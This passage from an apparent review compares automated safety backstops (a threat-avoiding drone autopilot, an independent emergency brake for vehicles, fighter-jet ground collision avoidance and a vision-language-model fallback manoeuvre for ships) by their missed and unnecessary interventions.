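For example, if α(h) is 0.1h per second, the aircraft can approach the edge at up to 100 metres per second when it is 1,000 metres away, but at no more than 10 metres per second when it is 100 metres away. At the edge, it must not move any closer. The software looks for the command that meets this condition for every enemy ship and is closest to the planned command.

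Participants took little damage with either autopilot when there were few ships. With more and faster ships, damage rose under the simple autopilot but stayed low for most participants under the one that avoided threats. Missions took longer with the threat-avoiding autopilot, partly because the aircraft made wide detours.

In a few runs with many ships, no command could meet all the conditions. The autopilot flew into the weapons range without warning, and people who didn't redirect it took damage. Agbeyibor and colleagues interpret this failure to redirect as over-reliance. The measure reduced the need for intervention but did not make people better at catching the remaining failures. An alarm when the calculation failed would have been an obvious improvement.

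Participants may also have had a poorer picture of the situation. With many ships, 70.3% correctly answered a question about it after flying with the simple autopilot, compared with 44.4% with the other autopilot. But one question was about how many red targets had appeared, while the second, which may have been harder, was about which quarter of the area had the fewest ships. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at their control station as much with either autopilot.

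### How many collisions does a cautious emergency brake miss?

A backstop can also act after both the main system and the supervisor have failed. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues designed an emergency braking system with its own laser scanner, so it doesn't depend on the main system's sensors (*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, 2026). This backup system monitors the strip of road the vehicle is about to cover and brakes if it finds something there that the vehicle would hit.

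The scanner takes ten readings a second, and any one of them can be wrong, so the brake usually engages only after two or three readings in a row indicate danger. If 5% of readings showed an obstacle that wasn't there, and these errors were independent, braking on one reading would be a mistake 5% of the time, but three false readings in a row would occur only about once in 8,000 times. Waiting for the third reading delays braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h covers 1.7 metres.

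The researchers simulated 200,000 encounters with a small target, about the size of a pedestrian, crossing in front of the vehicle. In 93,840 of them, even braking at the first reading would have been too late. The others divide as follows:

| | Brake command | No brake command |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable collision (34,663) | 26,276 (75.8%) | 8,387 (24.2%) |
| No collision (71,497) | 799 (1.12%) | 70,698 (98.9%) |

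The brake therefore kept unnecessary stops rare by missing almost a quarter of the avoidable collisions. The 75.8% may slightly overstate the brake's performance, because it counts commands, and a command doesn't guarantee that the vehicle stops in time. On average, commands came only 0.35 seconds before the impact would have happened.

The brake did far better when a vehicle that it was already tracking slowed down ahead. It missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, or 0.05%. This comparison shows how much time matters to accuracy. The software had been measuring the vehicle ahead for a while, whereas the crossing target had only just appeared. (The false alarm rate for vehicles ahead is unknown in practice, since only 18 of those trials would have ended without a collision.)

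In the crossing simulation, 97% of the scored brake commands were justified, but about a third of the scored encounters were collisions. If only one crossing in 1,000 would otherwise end in a collision, the same brake would make about 15 unnecessary stops for each necessary one. That estimate is pessimistic because the simulated targets all crossed within a few seconds of the vehicle's arrival, whereas most real pedestrians keep a greater distance.

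Even so, a brake like this could be valuable as a second barrier. If a supervisor misses 40% of dangerous situations, adding the brake would cut the share missed to about 10%, provided that the two fail independently and the brake's commands come in time. Together, the two would come close to the tenfold reduction in risk that engineers expect from the lowest grade of safety function.

### Why it works so well in fighter aircraft

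The most successful automatic backstop is probably the one that pulled the unconscious student pilot's F-16 out of its dive in 2016. Earlier systems only warned pilots about the ground, while this one takes control and pulls up. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, point out that a warning does not help a pilot who has blacked out in a hard turn, and that such a blackout incapacitates people for 28 seconds in total.

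Pilots would soon resent a system that did this too often. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, lists as a requirement that it should activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground. Designers achieve this by waiting until the last moment and then pulling up as hard as the aircraft and pilot can safely bear. Altunkaya and Özkol express the timing as a condition on the whole recovery:

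Smallest height above the terrain during the recovery = safety buffer

The system acted too early if the aircraft stays above the buffer, and too late if it drops below it. A conscious pilot who meant to pull up will normally have done so before the system acts, so the system rarely interrupts one. The pilot can still intervene during the recovery.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, credits it with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents. These figures leave out unnecessary activations, but air forces evidently consider those acceptable. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy will install the system on two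 more types of aircraft, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel's F-16s will soon get it too.

Because the ground doesn't move and the aircraft carries a digital map of it, waiting makes the decision more accurate without the risk that a hazard will suddenly appear. The emergency brake has no map of pedestrians, and when it waits, it fails to prevent a quarter of the avoidable collisions.

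A large ship turns and slows so gradually that its last chance to avoid a collision may come minutes before impact, when the other vessel can still change course. The COLREGs require early action, so the other crew may already have begun a manoeuvre by then. A ship's backstop would have to act earlier and on weaker evidence than a fighter's, so we should expect more unnecessary activations.

### Buying time on a ship

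Christensen and colleagues propose a more modest fallback for ships. After an alert, the vessel makes one short, cautious manoeuvre or holds its position until the remote operator takes over. The operator can override either action immediately with a joystick.

A *vision-language model* (an AI model that interprets images and text) chooses the manoeuvre from a camera picture with up to 15 possible paths drawn on it. In a test on 40 harbour scenes with hazards such as a fire, a person in the water or a flag warning of divers, the best model chose an action that human raters considered acceptable in 68% of scenes (95% confidence interval 52% to 80%). Always holding position was acceptable in 45% of scenes, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 50%.

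The best model took about 16 seconds to answer, while a faster one took 7 seconds and chose acceptably in 60% of scenes. These were 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better. The researchers also ran the whole sequence five times on a real vessel, but they triggered the alert by hand, so they did not test whether the vessel would recognise the danger on its own.

This backstop gives the supervisor more time, which should reduce late overrides. A camera might also detect a wooden boat that the radar has missed. But a fallback that chooses badly in a third of difficult scenes creates new situations that need an override, and the supervisor would have to judge them quickly.

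### The measures compared

| Measure | Missed interventions | Unnecessary interventions | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer notice | Fewer late overrides | Probably more, because early alarms are less accurate | Moderate for takeover, weak for the balance of errors |
| Amber alert after ten seconds (Bogg and Birrell) | More | Fewer | Weak: one experiment with a rough comparison |
| Attention monitor that steps in (Dehais and colleagues) | Uncovered lapses fell from 52 to 8 of 203 events | Stepped in for 9 of 151 attentive responses | Weak: 12 pilots and no comparison group |
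| Video about complacency | Fewer: 50% missed the fault, against 90% with a technical video | Not measured | Moderate for the immediate effect, none for lasting effects |
| Practice with faults | Probably fewer, because people check more | Unknown | Weak: a small laboratory experiment outside shipping |
| Approval mode | Fewer through silence | Sound manoeuvres go unexecuted if nobody responds | Reasoning only |
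| "Approve and execute now" button | Unknown, and haste could increase them | Probably fewer | Indirect: students' comments in one ship test |
| Earlier, more predictable turns (McPherson and colleagues) | Not reported | 42% to 63% fewer | Weak to moderate: 12 people in a simple game |
| Autopilot that avoids threats (Agbeyibor and colleagues) | Fewer occasions for them, but some people missed its failures | Not measured | Moderate for less damage, weak for supervision |
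| Independent emergency brake (Pan and colleagues) | Brakes in 76% of avoidable crossing collisions | Brakes in 1.12% of harmless crossings | Large simulation, no road test of the braking decision |
| Automatic ground collision avoidance | Prevents most crashes that pilots fail to prevent | Rare by design | Strong for fighter aircraft, weak as a guide to ships |
| Short fallback manoeuvre on a ship (Christensen and colleagues) | Probably fewer late overrides | Unknown | Weak: 40 scenes and five runs at sea |
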